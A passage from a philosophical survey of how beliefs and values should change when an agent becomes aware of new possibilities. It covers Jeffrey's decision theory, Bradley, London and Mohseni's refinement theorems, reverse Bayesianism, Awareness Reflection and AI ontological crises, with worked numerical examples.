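Attaching beliefs and values to the same propositions also makes them harder to tell apart. Suppose a farmer has a credence of 1/2 in rain, with a desirability of 1, and a credence of 1/2 in no rain, with a desirability of −1. We could also describe him as having a credence of 3/4 in rain, with a desirability of 2/3, and 1/4 in no rain, with a desirability of −2. The average desirability, weighted by credence, is 0 in both descriptions, and the second can be extended to every finer proposition without changing how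 he ranks them. The mathematician Ethan Bolker, who proved in 1966 which preferences fit Jeffrey's theory, showed that preferences determine credences uniquely only in special cases, such as when desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. An observer who knows only how the farmer ranks propositions may therefore be unable to tell whether a discovery has changed his beliefs or his values.

### What Bradley requires of desirabilities

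Bradley (2015), in a draft of *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, sets out to adapt Jeffrey's theory to agents who have not thought of everything and have not made up their minds about everything they have thought of. He objects that standard Bayesian theory confines uncertainty to the state of the world, when people are also unsure how valuable the consequences of their acts would be. He relies on Bolker's theorem and one by James Joyce. Joyce starts from both the agent's preferences and her judgments about which propositions are more likely, and those judgments would show whether the farmer expects rain.

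In the published book (2017), Bradley defines an agent's attitudes only on the propositions she is aware of, which belong to a larger set that the theorist can conceive of. De Canson contrasts this with the orthodox approach, in which the agent's own propositions cover every possibility from the start. Bradley asks the agent to be conservative when her awareness grows, revising an attitude only if she has learned something that gives her a reason to. Finding out that her categories were too coarse is not such a reason. He concludes that her credences in the old, coarse propositions should stay the same after a refinement, and that the ratios between those credences should stay the same after an expansion.

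Bradley states his principle for attitudes in general, but this conclusion concerns credences. If we also apply the principle to desirabilities, the tenant must keep the value of 2 for renting at a higher rent when she first thinks of renovation. The desirabilities of the two cases must then average 2, so they cannot be 5 and 3.

That seems too strict, because people often find they had misjudged a prospect when they consider its details. Bradley accepts that new possibilities can prompt further thought, which may lead an agent to revise old attitudes, but he treats this as a later step. The two steps are fairly easy to separate for credences. Someone can hear that a third horse has entered a race and only afterward wonder whether it will get in the way of the other two. The steps are harder to separate for desirabilities, because the tenant has no view about a renovated apartment until she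 has thought about it, and the same thinking may change her view of the higher rent.

### Refining before choosing

The weaker requirement that London and Mohseni propose would let the tenant change the old value of 2 when she thinks of renovation.

They imagine an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange. Both think their only options are to divide it or fight over it. After some thought, they realize there are different ways to divide an orange. The arborist mostly wants the seeds, to grow more orange trees, and the baker mostly wants the rind, to flavor pastries. If the arborist takes the seeds and the baker takes the rind, both do better than either expected from sharing.

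London and Mohseni model this as the division of an act A into two finer acts, "A and B₁" and "A and B₂". Before refining, the agent doesn't know what B₁ and B₂ will be, but she has a probability distribution over four numbers: the desirabilities she will give to the two finer acts, u₁ and u₂, and the credences she will have in performing them. Let q be her later credence that she performs A in the first way, given that she performs it at all. The refinement reflection principle requires her present desirability for A to equal the average she expects to arrive at:

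D(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂].

This is a norm that people often violate. If someone's vague vacation plans always look worse once she works out the details, she ought to think less of her vague plans before working them out.

Suppose the arborist gives sharing a desirability of 0 and fighting −1. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Way of sharing | Credence, given that they share | Desirability for the arborist |
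|---|---|---|
| Arborist gets the seeds, baker gets the rind | 1/2 | 4 |
| Arborist gets the rind, baker gets the seeds | 1/2 | −4 |

The average is 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × (−4) = 0, so her original judgment of sharing was consistent with the reflection principle. But now that she can tell the two ways apart and choose between them, she can take the seeds and get 4.

London and Mohseni prove in general that an agent who refines her best available act can expect a better best option afterward if she obeys the reflection principle, thinks the two finer acts might differ in value, and is not certain which of them she would perform. The larger of two numbers is never below a weighted average of them, and is above it if they differ and both weights are positive. So the expected value of the larger number exceeds the expected value of the average, which by the reflection principle is the act's present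 desirability. If the arborist had thought there was only a half chance of finding ways worth 4 and −4, and a half chance that all ways of sharing were worth 0, her expected gain would have been 2.

The act she refines has to be her best one. If she could sell her claim to the orange for something worth 5, dividing "share" into ways worth 4 and −4 would gain her nothing. Refining also takes time and effort. London and Mohseni show that if each refinement brings a smaller expected gain than the last, she should continue until the next gain is worth less than the time and effort it would take. If the expected gains are 2, 1 and 0.5, and each refinement takes time and effort worth 0.8, she should refine twice.

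The worse she would have chosen without refining, the more she gains from it. If the arborist had been 90 percent sure that she would end up with the seeds whenever they shared, sharing would have been worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × (−4) = 3.2 from the start, and refining would have gained her only 0.8. After she decides to take the seeds, her credence that sharing means getting them rises to 1, and the desirability of "we share the orange" rises from 0 to 4. It rises because she now knows what she will do, while she values the seeds and rind just as she did when she first compared them.

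Credences can change in this model too. Suppose her credences were 0.5 in sharing, 0.3 in fighting and 0.2 in walking away. After thinking about how to share, she gives sharing a weight of 0.75. Dividing all three weights by their total, 1.25, gives credences of 0.6, 0.24 and 0.16. The ratio of fighting to walking away is still 3 to 2, but sharing has risen relative to both. London and Mohseni acknowledge that this relaxes reverse Bayesianism, which would have left the ratio of sharing to fighting unchanged.

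London and Mohseni also apply refinement to moral dilemmas. Someone may have to choose between a compassionate act and an honest one without knowing how much of one value to give up for the other. If she thinks of a way to be compassionate that is also more honest than the alternative, she no longer has to weigh the two values. London and Mohseni prove that this happens with positive probability, provided she already gives positive probability to a range of cases in which it happens. The theorem adds little to that assumption, but the example shows that she can sometimes settle a conflict between her values by finding a better option instead of deciding how to trade them off.

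### Refining when someone else is affected

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. London and Mohseni consider such a game between two players with two acts each, and let one player divide one of her acts in two. This changes both players' payoffs by random amounts that average zero. Their theorem is that the players' combined payoff will then be above zero on average, at the equilibrium where that payoff is highest. (In an equilibrium, neither player could do better by changing only her own strategy.) When both players prefer the same version of the divided act, the player who divided it will use that version and both gain. When they disagree, London and Mohseni argue, the combined payoff is at least zero on average.

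Even if the combined payoff rises, one player can lose. The theorem requires only that the changes to the two players' payoffs are not perfectly opposed, but its proof assumes that they do not even tend to be opposed, and the result can fail without this stronger assumption. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. In equilibrium, both show heads half the time and average 0. Suppose the first player discovers two ways of showing heads. One raises her payoff by 0.1 and lowers her opponent's by 0.2, whichever side the opponent shows, and the other does the reverse. She will use the first way. At the new equilibrium she still shows heads half the time, but she averages 0.05 and her opponent averages −0.1, so the combined payoff falls. Adding a 1 percent chance that both players prefer the same way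 would satisfy the theorem's stated condition, but the combined payoff would still fall on average.

The result on bargaining is closer to the story of the orange. London and Mohseni use John Nash's solution, under which two parties choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains over having no agreement. If the arborist and the baker treat the orange as a single thing, each gets half, worth 0.5. If she cares only about seeds and he only about rind, giving her all the seeds and him all the rind is worth 1 to each. If she puts three quarters of the weight on seeds and he three quarters on rind, the same division is worth 0.75 to each. If they have the same weights, they have no reason to trade and stay at 0.5.

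London and Mohseni conclude that both parties gain whenever their weights differ, and therefore that both can expect to gain from refining. The first claim is too strong. Suppose a small piece of rind is almost as good as all of it, while each extra seed is worth nearly as much as the last. If the arborist puts a weight of 0.6 on seeds and the baker puts 0.4 on them, Nash's solution gives the arborist about nine tenths of the seeds and leaves the baker worse off than an equal split of everything would. London and Mohseni assume that making more divisions possible never lowers either party's payoff, which is not true of Nash's solution in general. Both parties might still gain on average, since neither knows beforehand who will care more about seeds, but their proof does not show this.

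### Whether refining values is more than learning facts

London and Mohseni claim that one cannot reduce refining values to learning facts. Their main evidence is a contrast with I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent deciding alone. In games, free information can lower a player's expected utility, because other players may respond to what she knows. London and Mohseni say that refining values still brings gains in games. But the two results are hard to compare, because Good's theorem is about the agent who learns and theirs is about the combined payoff of both players. In the game of matching pennies above, the refinement lowers even the combined payoff.

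The story of the orange also allows a purely factual reading. The arborist presumably wanted to grow rare trees all along. When she stopped to think, she realized that she needed only the seeds to do so.

Still, she gained more than information. Sharing would still have been worth 0 if she had known what each way of sharing was worth but a coin toss had decided between them, or if she could have chosen between two closed boxes without knowing which held the seeds. She gets 4 only because she can both tell the two ways apart and choose between them. London and Mohseni's refinement gives her the knowledge and the new options together, whereas Good's agent has the same options throughout. This difference from Good's theorem is in what she can do, and it doesn't show that she found out about her values in some special way.

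Evaluation enters the model when the agent assigns desirabilities to the finer acts. Yudkowsky's example of the chimpanzee shows that two people can agree about all the facts and still assign different desirabilities. But London and Mohseni represent desirabilities as random quantities that the agent observes after refining her acts, much as she might observe the result of an experiment. In the 1970s the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot had already treated a person's values as an unknown quantity that she learns about by conditionalization. The theorem gives the agent an equally good reason to stop and think about what she wants whether she discovers her values by thinking or forms them then. London and Mohseni exclude transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent, and say they are modeling an agent who specifies her existing commitments more precisely.

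### Utility without complete worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski (2020) uses Jeffrey's theory to criticize a more basic assumption, which he calls reductive utility. On this view, a possible world is a complete physical description of the universe, in terms of quarks or whatever turns out to be fundamental, and a rational agent has a utility function that computes a number from this description. If she cares about beauty, her utility function has to contain a procedure for detecting beauty in arrangements of quarks.

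An agent like this is very vulnerable to an ontological crisis. If physicists replace quarks with something else, her utility function no longer has an input. Demski points out that Jeffrey and Bolker don't need complete worlds. Their agent assigns desirabilities directly to propositions, and every proposition can be divided further, so she never reaches a complete description. Propositions about tables have the same standing as propositions about quarks, since she infers both from experience. Her desirabilities for general and detailed propositions have to fit the averaging formula, but neither kind is more basic.

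Demski illustrates the difference with a button that an agent can press on any day. Pressing it once is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. No program can compute the utility of a whole history from its daily record, because if the agent never presses the button, the program will search forever for a press. But she can still judge her prospects. Suppose she has a credence of 0.1 that she will never press it, and divides the other 0.9 among the days, with 0.45 for the first day, 0.225 for the second and so on. Her prospects are worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8. If she lets the first day pass, her credence that she will ever press it falls to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, and her prospects are worth about 6.4. So she can see that she should press the button now without evaluating any complete history.

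This suggests how de Blanc's agent could have avoided losing its goal. It could have assigned a desirability directly to "the room is warm", instead of valuing a warm room through a formula about atoms, and kept that desirability after giving up its theory of atoms. Demski doesn't discuss ontological crises in the post, but a review published with it lists them as one of two problems with reductive utility that his proposal might solve.

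The reviewer agrees that the problem is real but thinks Jeffrey's theory provides only a hint of a solution. A full solution would explain what language the propositions belong to and how the agent revises their desirabilities as it makes observations. Demski prefers a theory based on logical induction, in which an agent may revise its expectations in any way that doesn't make it too easy to exploit with a series of bets. The reviewer doubts that this is enough, and also argues that an agent can keep an ordinary utility function if it defines the function in terms of the things it cares about, such as human welfare, instead of microscopic physics.

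### Which new proposition is the old one

Suppose the agent has kept "the room is warm" and learned quantum physics. To plan, it needs a desirability for a quantum proposition Q. By the averaging formula, this is

D(Q) = P(warm | Q) × D(warm and Q) + P(not warm | Q) × D(not warm and Q).

If a warm room is worth 10 and a cold one 0, and the agent is 90 percent sure that the room is warm given Q, then Q is worth 9. This is de Blanc's calculation with the agent's credences in place of his map φ. It depends on two judgments that Jeffrey's theory does not provide. The agent has to know how likely the room is to be warm given Q, so it must already have connected the new physics with its old idea of warmth. It also has to judge that a warm room is worth 10 whatever else Q implies about it. Both judgments seem easy for a warm room. But an agent that values diamonds and learns about neutrons has to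 decide whether "diamond made of carbon-14" is worth as much as "diamond", and it can't work out the values of different kinds of diamond by averaging them.

The same difficulty can arise when the old words remain in use. Bradley gives the example of someone who thinks that only two horses, Speedy and Steady, can enter a race, and then hears of a third. Suppose she has bet on Speedy. A win for Speedy is worth 10 to her and a win for Steady −10, and at first she gives each a credence of 0.5. If the third horse wins, the bookmaker will return her stake, so that result is worth 0 to her. She gives it a credence of 0.2.

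| | Credence before | Credence after | Desirability before | Desirability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady wins | 0.5 | 0.4 | −10 | −10 |
| Speedy loses | 0.5 | 0.6 | −10 | −6.7 |

Before the agent heard of the newcomer, "Steady wins" and "Speedy loses" were the same proposition for her. Now she assigns them different credences and desirabilities. If she is supposed to leave her attitude to the old proposition unchanged, she has to know which of the two it was.

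Bradley has since accepted a proposal by the philosopher Joe Roussos for the corresponding problem about credences. The agent chooses how to map her old propositions onto the new ones, then preserves her attitudes under that map. In the race, it seems natural to match the old proposition with "Steady wins", though in other cases it is more natural to treat the discovery as dividing an old proposition. The proposal removes the contradiction, and one could extend it to desirabilities. But Bradley grants that it still needs an explanation of why one map is better than another.

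Demski responded to the similar worry about goals by doubting that such work ever has to end. In the discussion of the post, he imagined someone who sees the world partly as a classical economist does and partly as a hippie does. The two outlooks are mostly about different things, so she can't combine their values by averaging them. She has to do some philosophy, and she may never reach a final set of objects to which all her values apply. Jeffrey's theory suits her better than reductive utility does because she can act on the desirabilities she has while she keeps thinking, though she can't use it to choose among ways of reconciling the two outlooks.

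Refinement mostly avoids these problems. When the arborist divides "we share the orange", the old proposition remains, and it is true exactly when one of the new ones is. She can therefore check her new desirabilities against the old one and ask which she should revise. London and Mohseni extend this to completely new acts by treating them as parts of a catch-all act, "something I have not thought of". The agent then needs both a credence and a desirability for the catch-all. Their theorem is also less useful here, because it is about refining the best available act, and nobody can simply decide to do something she hasn't thought of.

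The theory gives much less guidance when an agent abandons a proposition. Someone who believed in caloric and valued it might have given "this house is full of caloric" a desirability of 10. When she becomes certain that caloric does not exist, her credence in that proposition falls to zero. The averaging formula then no longer applies to it, because the weights P(Aᵢ | A) require dividing by P(A). Her remaining desirabilities can satisfy the formula whether she transfers the 10 to the motion of particles, transfers it to electricity or drops it.

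## Which belief-side results hold for values

Jeffrey's theory attaches credences and desirabilities to the same propositions, which suggests that each rule for revising credences may have a counterpart for values. Several do, but the arguments for the credence rules often don't apply to their counterparts. Philosophers have also tested the rules for credences much more thoroughly than those for values.

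### Two objections to reverse Bayesianism

Reverse Bayesianism requires a discovery to leave the ratios between old credences unchanged. Steele and Stefánsson think this is wrong when the discovery bears on which of the old possibilities is true. One of their examples is a cinema that shows one foreign film each evening. Suppose a woman thinks tonight's film is equally likely to be a thriller or a comedy. She then realizes that the language of the film could be easy or hard, which she had not considered. The owner has simple tastes, so she gives easy language a credence of 0.8. She associates easy language with thrillers, so her credence in a thriller is 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is hard. (The numbers are only illustrative.) Her credence in a thriller is now

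0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

The ratio of thriller to comedy has risen from 1 to about 1.6, and she doesn't seem to have made a mistake.

A defender of the rule could say that she made her mistake earlier, because she already knew about the owner and so should have expected a thriller from the start. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she could not have concluded this until she thought of language as something that makes a film easy or hard. Another defense divides the change into two steps. She first becomes aware of the language's difficulty and keeps her old ratio, and then revises her credences using what she knows about the owner. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step hard to explain, because she learns nothing new between the two steps.

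A defender can also deny that the propositions stayed the same after the discovery. Before Einstein, physicists could already ask whether light would have the same measured speed however fast the observer was moving. Special relativity made them more confident that it would. On this defense, the same words expressed a different proposition after Einstein, so there was no old ratio to preserve. Steele and Stefánsson consider this ad hoc. The physicists would naturally say they had been considering the same hypothesis all along.

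Anna Mahtani's *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* presents two cases that have the same structure but call for different responses. In the first, a guest is staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord. She hears singing in the shower and thinks it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to her that there might be another tenant. In the second, someone is about to see a fair coin tossed and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. She then becomes aware that some coins show Stonehenge instead.

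| | Landlord / heads | Bob / lion | Other tenant / Stonehenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, in both cases | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| Afterward, for the singer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Afterward, for the coin | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

It seems right for the guest to take credence equally from Bob and the landlord, which makes "a tenant is singing" more likely than before. But discovering the Stonehenge possibility gives no reason to think tails more likely, so all its credence should come from the lion. Taken literally, reverse Bayesianism rules out even suspecting another tenant. "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" had the same credence before, so they must have the same credence now, which leaves none for another tenant.

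Steele and Stefánsson restrict the rule so that it preserves a ratio only if the discovery is irrelevant to comparing the two propositions. This version works for the guest, but Mahtani points out that it allows the wrong answer for the coin. Heads and the lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so the discovery counts as irrelevant to comparing them, and they must remain equally likely. Any credence in Stonehenge then pushes heads below 1/2. A rule based only on the old credences and the logical relations among the possibilities can't give the right answer in both cases, because the cases don't differ in those respects.

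Mahtani explains this by saying that the guest already had an attitude to there being another tenant, although the possibility had not crossed her mind. She would have been only mildly surprised to learn suddenly of another tenant on a first visit to what looked like communal housing, but astonished to learn of one in the small home of two close friends.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues instead that a theory has to explain how an agent's list of possibilities changes before asking how she should extend her credences. If she must first match her old propositions with new ones, the guest can match "a tenant is singing" with "Bob is singing", and the person watching the coin can match "the lion lands face up" with "tails". Both then preserve their old ratios. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, adopts this matching but argues that the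 improved rule for preserving ratios still has counterexamples. Romanovskiy still finds the rule useful because a change in the ratios can be a sign that an agent should reconsider how she has framed her problem.

### Holidays before and after emissions

Dietrich's affine rule is the counterpart for values, and a similar example poses a problem for it. A traveler can spend her holiday at home, or go away by train or by plane. She then becomes aware that emissions from travel warm the climate.

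| | Home | Train | Plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility before | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Utility after | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An affine transformation that keeps home at 0 and the train at 1 must also keep the plane at 2, so the traveler has broken the rule. Before the discovery, she was indifferent between taking the train for certain and tossing a coin between home and the plane, because the toss was worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The toss is now worth −0.5, so she would rather stay at home. Invariant risk preferences forbids this reversal, but few people would call her irrational.

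Her case resembles the one at the cinema. Emissions bear on how good a flight is compared with a train journey, just as the difficulty of the language bears on how likely a thriller is compared with a comedy. Mahtani's pair of cases also has a counterpart for values. Suppose a second traveler has the same utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and learns the same facts about emissions, but doesn't mind them, so her utilities stay the same. No rule that uses only the old utilities and the content of the discovery can require both travelers' responses. The guest and the person watching the coin respond differently because their background knowledge differs, but the two travelers could agree about every fact, and neither need be mistaken about the world.

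One reply is that the first traveler's beliefs changed but her values did not. Perhaps she already cared about the climate and has now learned that flying harms it. She values a pleasant flight at 2 and the harm at −3, as she always did. This reply is convincing if she had already made sacrifices for the climate. If she had never thought about the climate, the −3 is a new judgment that no one could have worked out from all her old preferences.

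The reply that the old items did not survive is more natural for values than for beliefs. The traveler used to picture a pleasant flight and now pictures one that warms the climate. Dietrich notes that Savage's outcomes should ideally include everything that ultimately matters to the agent. If emissions matter to her, "plane" was never a complete outcome. In Dietrich's model, she replaces it with two outcomes, harmful and harmless flights. The affine rule then covers only home and the train, and it requires only that she still prefer the train.

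If a change in how much she wants to fly is enough to show that flying has become a different outcome, this reply protects the rule from every possible counterexample. On the belief side, Mahtani similarly warns that reverse Bayesianism would have no content if every discovery replaced all the old propositions.

A defender can avoid this by specifying the old outcome before looking at the new preferences. Suppose the old "plane" meant a flight with no harmful side effects. The rule then implies that such a flight is still worth 2. One could test this by offering the traveler a choice between the train and a coin toss between home and an emission-free flight. If she is still indifferent, she has followed the rule, and if she no longer wants to fly at all, she has broken it. On this reading the rule has content, but it doesn't help her choose a holiday, because the flight she can actually take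 is the harmful one, a new outcome whose utility the rule does not determine. Alternatively, the defender could say that the old outcome was the actual flight, with whatever effects it has. That outcome has survived, and the rule is then wrong about her preferences.

Dividing the change into two steps is also more plausible for values. She first becomes aware of emissions while keeping her utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and then works out how much emissions matter to her. People do sometimes reflect this way after learning something. But the affine rule would then apply only between her discovery and her reflection on it, when she has little reason to book anything.

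Bradley's maxim that an agent should change an attitude only for a reason applies to values as well as beliefs. But it doesn't establish either rule, because the discovery may itself be a reason to change the attitude. For example, hearing about emissions gives the traveler a reason to want the flight less.

### Deferring to a more aware self

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson reject any general rule for responding to a discovery, but they defend a rule called Awareness Reflection for an agent who expects to make a discovery. If she predicts that her awareness will grow and that nothing else will happen to her, her current credence in a proposition should equal the average credence she expects to have in it later.

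They illustrate it with someone choosing between going to the beach and staying home. She can think of sun and cloud, but she suspects there is another kind of weather she has overlooked. She believes that once she has thought of it, her credences are equally likely to take either of two forms.

| | Now | Later, first case | Later, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Cloud | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
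| Something else | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Her present credence in sun is the average of her possible later ones, since 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. The same is true of cloud, so she obeys Awareness Reflection. But she is certain that she will break reverse Bayesianism, because she now considers sun and cloud equally likely and knows she will soon consider one of them three times as likely as the other. An agent who instead planned to keep all her old credences would obey both rules, so Awareness Reflection is less demanding than reverse Bayesianism.

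Steele and Stefánsson support it with a Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee an agent a loss, even though she considers each one fair when she accepts it. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 that her credence in sun will become 0.4, but her current credence in sun, conditional on that change, is 0.6. A bookmaker can then make a Dutch book against her with three bets.

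| Bet | Price | What it pays |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 1 if her credence becomes 0.4 and it is sunny |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 if her credence does not become 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 if her credence becomes 0.4 |

Each bet's price is its expected payout by her own credences, and she pays 0.7 in total. If her credence does not become 0.4, she collects 0.6 from bet B. If it does, she collects 0.2 from bet C, and the bookmaker offers her another 0.4 for a promise to pay 1 if it is sunny, a price she now considers fair. Anything she wins on bet A goes to keeping that promise, so she again receives 0.6. She loses 0.1 in every case.

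The argument applies only to an agent who has credences about her later credences and is sure that nothing like a mind-altering drug will interfere with them. Steele and Stefánsson grant that one might doubt whether these conditions ever hold. They reply that the agent doesn't have to predict what she will discover, only how it might affect her credences in things she already knows about.

Under Steele and Stefánsson's corresponding norm for choices, Preference Awareness Reflection, an agent should not predict that greater awareness alone will reverse her preference between two acts. They say that no Dutch book of the usual kind works against someone who breaks this norm, so they argue instead that she would pay to restrict her own options. Suppose she prefers going to the beach but predicts that she will prefer to stay home once she thinks of a kind of weather she has not yet considered.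 She should then be willing to pay someone to remove the option of staying home. She would be paying to act on less information rather than more, which they consider irrational.

Paying to restrict one's own later choices can be sensible. A father exhausted by toddlers might have a vasectomy so that he can't act on a later wish for another child, because he remembers the sleepless nights better now than he will then. The beachgoer, in contrast, expects to know more later.

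This is a weaker argument than the Dutch book. Someone caught in a Dutch book loses money, which she doesn't want either before or after the discovery. The beachgoer's fee buys something she now wants, and it is a waste only if her later preference is the better one. To ensure that it is, Steele and Stefánsson assume that her later self differs from her only in being more aware. They exclude discoveries that change a person's fundamental values, as Paul thinks becoming a parent can. The norm therefore applies to the traveler only if hearing about emissions made her more aware without changing her fundamental values. Steele and Stefánsson think there is no general way to tell whether a change in credence after a discovery is stable, and it seems no easier to tell for values.

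Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, also apply reflection to the values of outcomes. If v₁ to vₙ are the value functions an agent might have after becoming more aware, her present value for an outcome o should be

v(o) = P(v₁) × v₁(o) + … + P(vₙ) × vₙ(o).

This resembles the reflection principle that London and Mohseni adopt for refined acts. Suppose the traveler has not yet heard of emissions but suspects that she has overlooked something about flying. She thinks that once she learns what it is, the plane is equally likely to still be worth 2 to her or to be worth −1. The plane should then be worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5 to her now, and she should already take the train.

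The formula applies only if she expects her credences in the relevant events to stay the same and doesn't care which values she ends up with. (If her credences may change too, she has to average the products of credence and value.) Her possible value functions must also share a zero point and a unit. Credences automatically share a scale, because 0 and 1 mean the same thing before and after a discovery, but utilities don't. Multiplying the utilities in the second future by 10 gives 0 for home, 10 for the train and −10 for the plane, which represent the same preferences. But the average for the plane is now 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4, so she should prefer staying home to flying, instead of the reverse.

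She could fix the scale by assuming that home and the train have the same values in both futures. But this is an assumption about which values a discovery leaves unchanged, similar to the one in the affine rule. Reflection about credences needs no such assumption.

The agent also needs probabilities for her later values. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that she observe people like her who have already had the experience, and consider how similar decisions have turned out for her. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin propose a pessimistic version of this approach for environmental interventions, where they expect surprises to be bad. Steele and Stefánsson would distinguish more finely between types of decision. Someone changing careers, for example, might expect surprises to be moderately good as often as moderately bad. If the agent may become a very different person, Steele and Stefánsson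 advise her to consider only those future selves who are more enlightened than she is. She then needs a standard for judging which values are more enlightened.

### What values could be scored against

Beliefs can be judged by their accuracy, because they can be true or false. Accuracy arguments support a rule by showing that people who follow it can expect their credences to be closer to the truth. A common measure of inaccuracy assigns 1 to each true proposition and 0 to each false one, then adds up the squared differences between these numbers and the agent's credences. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in rain and also 0.6 in no rain. If it rains, her inaccuracy is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52, and it is the same if it stays dry. With a credence of 0.5 in each, her inaccuracy would be only 0.5 in either case, so she has a reason to make her credences add up to 1. James Joyce gave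 an argument of this kind for the laws of probability in 1998, and Hilary Greaves and David Wallace gave one for conditionalization in 2006.

In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew takes six arguments for conditionalization, some based on accuracy and some on practical benefits, and asks what they support when an agent gains awareness instead of evidence. Depending on the argument, the result is a norm that permits any response, a modest reflection principle, or a conservative norm that Pettigrew considers implausibly strict. He concludes that rationality constrains our response to new possibilities much less than our response to new evidence.

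Accuracy can be used to judge the results even though it does not support a single rule. Suppose the person who became aware of Stonehenge lowers her credence in heads to 0.4 and raises her credence in tails to 0.6. Over many tosses of a fair coin, her average inaccuracy will be 0.52, compared with 0.5 if she had left both at 1/2. She therefore has a reason to leave them unchanged that does not depend on any theory of awareness growth.

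A similar argument works for values only if there is something a utility can be close to or far from. Moral realists, who think some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them, can compare a utility with the true value. If flying is bad, the traveler's −1 may be closer to the truth than her earlier 2. Realists can also give an accuracy argument for the reflection formula, because the probability-weighted average of the possible true values always has the smallest expected squared error. Suppose she thinks the true value of the flight is equally likely to be 2 or −1. The average, 0.5, is off by 1.5 either way, so its expected squared error is 2.25. An estimate of 2 has an expected squared error of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 9 = 4.5.

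The argument does not support the affine rule, however, because following the rule would preserve any mistake in the traveler's old utility for flying. The argument also assumes that true values have a unit, so that we can measure how far an estimate is from them. And much of what decision theorists call utility is taste. Even a realist may doubt that there is a fact, independent of the traveler, about how much more pleasant a train journey is than a week at home.

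Others think that what is good for a person is what she would want if she were fully informed and reasoned well. This view suits awareness growth, because being fully informed naturally includes being aware of all the relevant possibilities. It would also explain why the traveler should defer to her more aware self, who is closer to that ideal. But the ideal may depend on the order of her discoveries. Someone who hears about emissions before her first flight may end up with different values from someone who has loved flying for 20 years. If both have reasoned well, there are two ideals, and a change that brings the traveler closer to one could take her further from the other.

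Subjectivists think there is no standard for values beyond what a person actually wants. On this view, the traveler's old and new utilities are both correct, because each set describes what she wanted at the time. She can be wrong about how much she will enjoy a flight, or even about her own desires, but these errors are false beliefs, which ordinary accuracy arguments already cover. A subjectivist can still ask her to have consistent preferences at any one time, and can warn her about what she could lose by binding herself. But a subjectivist can't say that hearing about emissions brought her basic values closer to a correct standard.

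### New states and new outcomes

Reverse Bayesianism and the affine rule both leave the agent to assign her own numbers to whatever is new, as the patient had to do for hearing damage. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, call the lack of a rule for setting the new probabilities a key feature of Karni and Vierø's model.

She has more guidance on the probability than on the utility. Records of similar medicines may show how often they damage hearing. Some philosophers think a person's evidence always determines a single rational credence, for example by requiring her to spread her credence as evenly as the evidence allows. Pettigrew does not adopt this view, but he thinks spreading credence evenly can be reasonable. Someone who knows nothing about Jan's politics might give a credence of 1/3 each to Jan's being a liberal, a centrist or a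 conservative. If he then learns that liberals divide into two schools, he may reasonably give each of the four positions a credence of 1/4. This breaks reverse Bayesianism, because he now thinks Jan is twice as likely to be a liberal as a centrist, but it gives him a credence for each new possibility.

Nothing similar works for utilities, because they have no fixed total to divide and no natural limits. If hearing damage has a utility of −1, no credence in it can reduce the medicine's expected utility below −1. But a low enough utility for hearing damage can reduce it to any level, even if the credence stays at 0.2. A bad guess about the utility of a new outcome can therefore do more harm than a bad guess about its probability.

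In another respect, a new outcome is easier to accommodate than a new state. Credences must add up to 1, so when the patient gives some credence to a new state, she has to take it from the old ones. But she can give hearing damage any utility she likes and leave her other utilities alone. Reverse Bayesianism therefore governs a change she can't avoid, while the affine rule forbids changes she doesn't need to make, except a change of scale. This helps explain why economists found it natural to hold utilities fixed, but it doesn't show that a discovery never gives her a reason to change them.

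### When no old outcome survives

Suppose someone who sorts her possible futures into rich and poor falls ill and starts sorting them into healthy and sick instead. Her new list covers the same futures, but neither "rich" nor "poor" is on it, so she has no preserved outcomes. Dietrich gives an abstract example in which no outcome and only one state survive, and he calls his first two rules vacuous in that case. No outcome has both an old and a new utility for the affine rule to compare, and the proportional rule has no ratio to preserve. The athlete with the addictive painkiller in Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) was in a milder version of this position, because his old outcomes survived but only one of his old states did.

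The person who fell ill can still connect her two lists by making a finer one, with "rich and healthy", "rich and sick" and so on. If she can assign utilities and credences to these, she can calculate a utility for "healthy" by averaging. An agent in an ontological crisis may have no such finer list. Yudkowsky's diamond maximizer valued arrangements of indivisible atoms, and according to its new theory no such atoms exist. So its old and new outcomes aren't two ways of grouping the same finer outcomes.

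Matching old propositions with new ones does not help either, because it requires every old proposition to have a counterpart in the new list. Awareness Reflection and the similar principle for values also stop applying. They require the agent to average her later attitudes to things she can think about now, and she will have no later attitude to anything she no longer has a concept for. Steele and Stefánsson compare replacing concepts to the scientific revolutions that Thomas Kuhn described. They suspect it may be beyond the scope of decision theory, but think it worth investigating.

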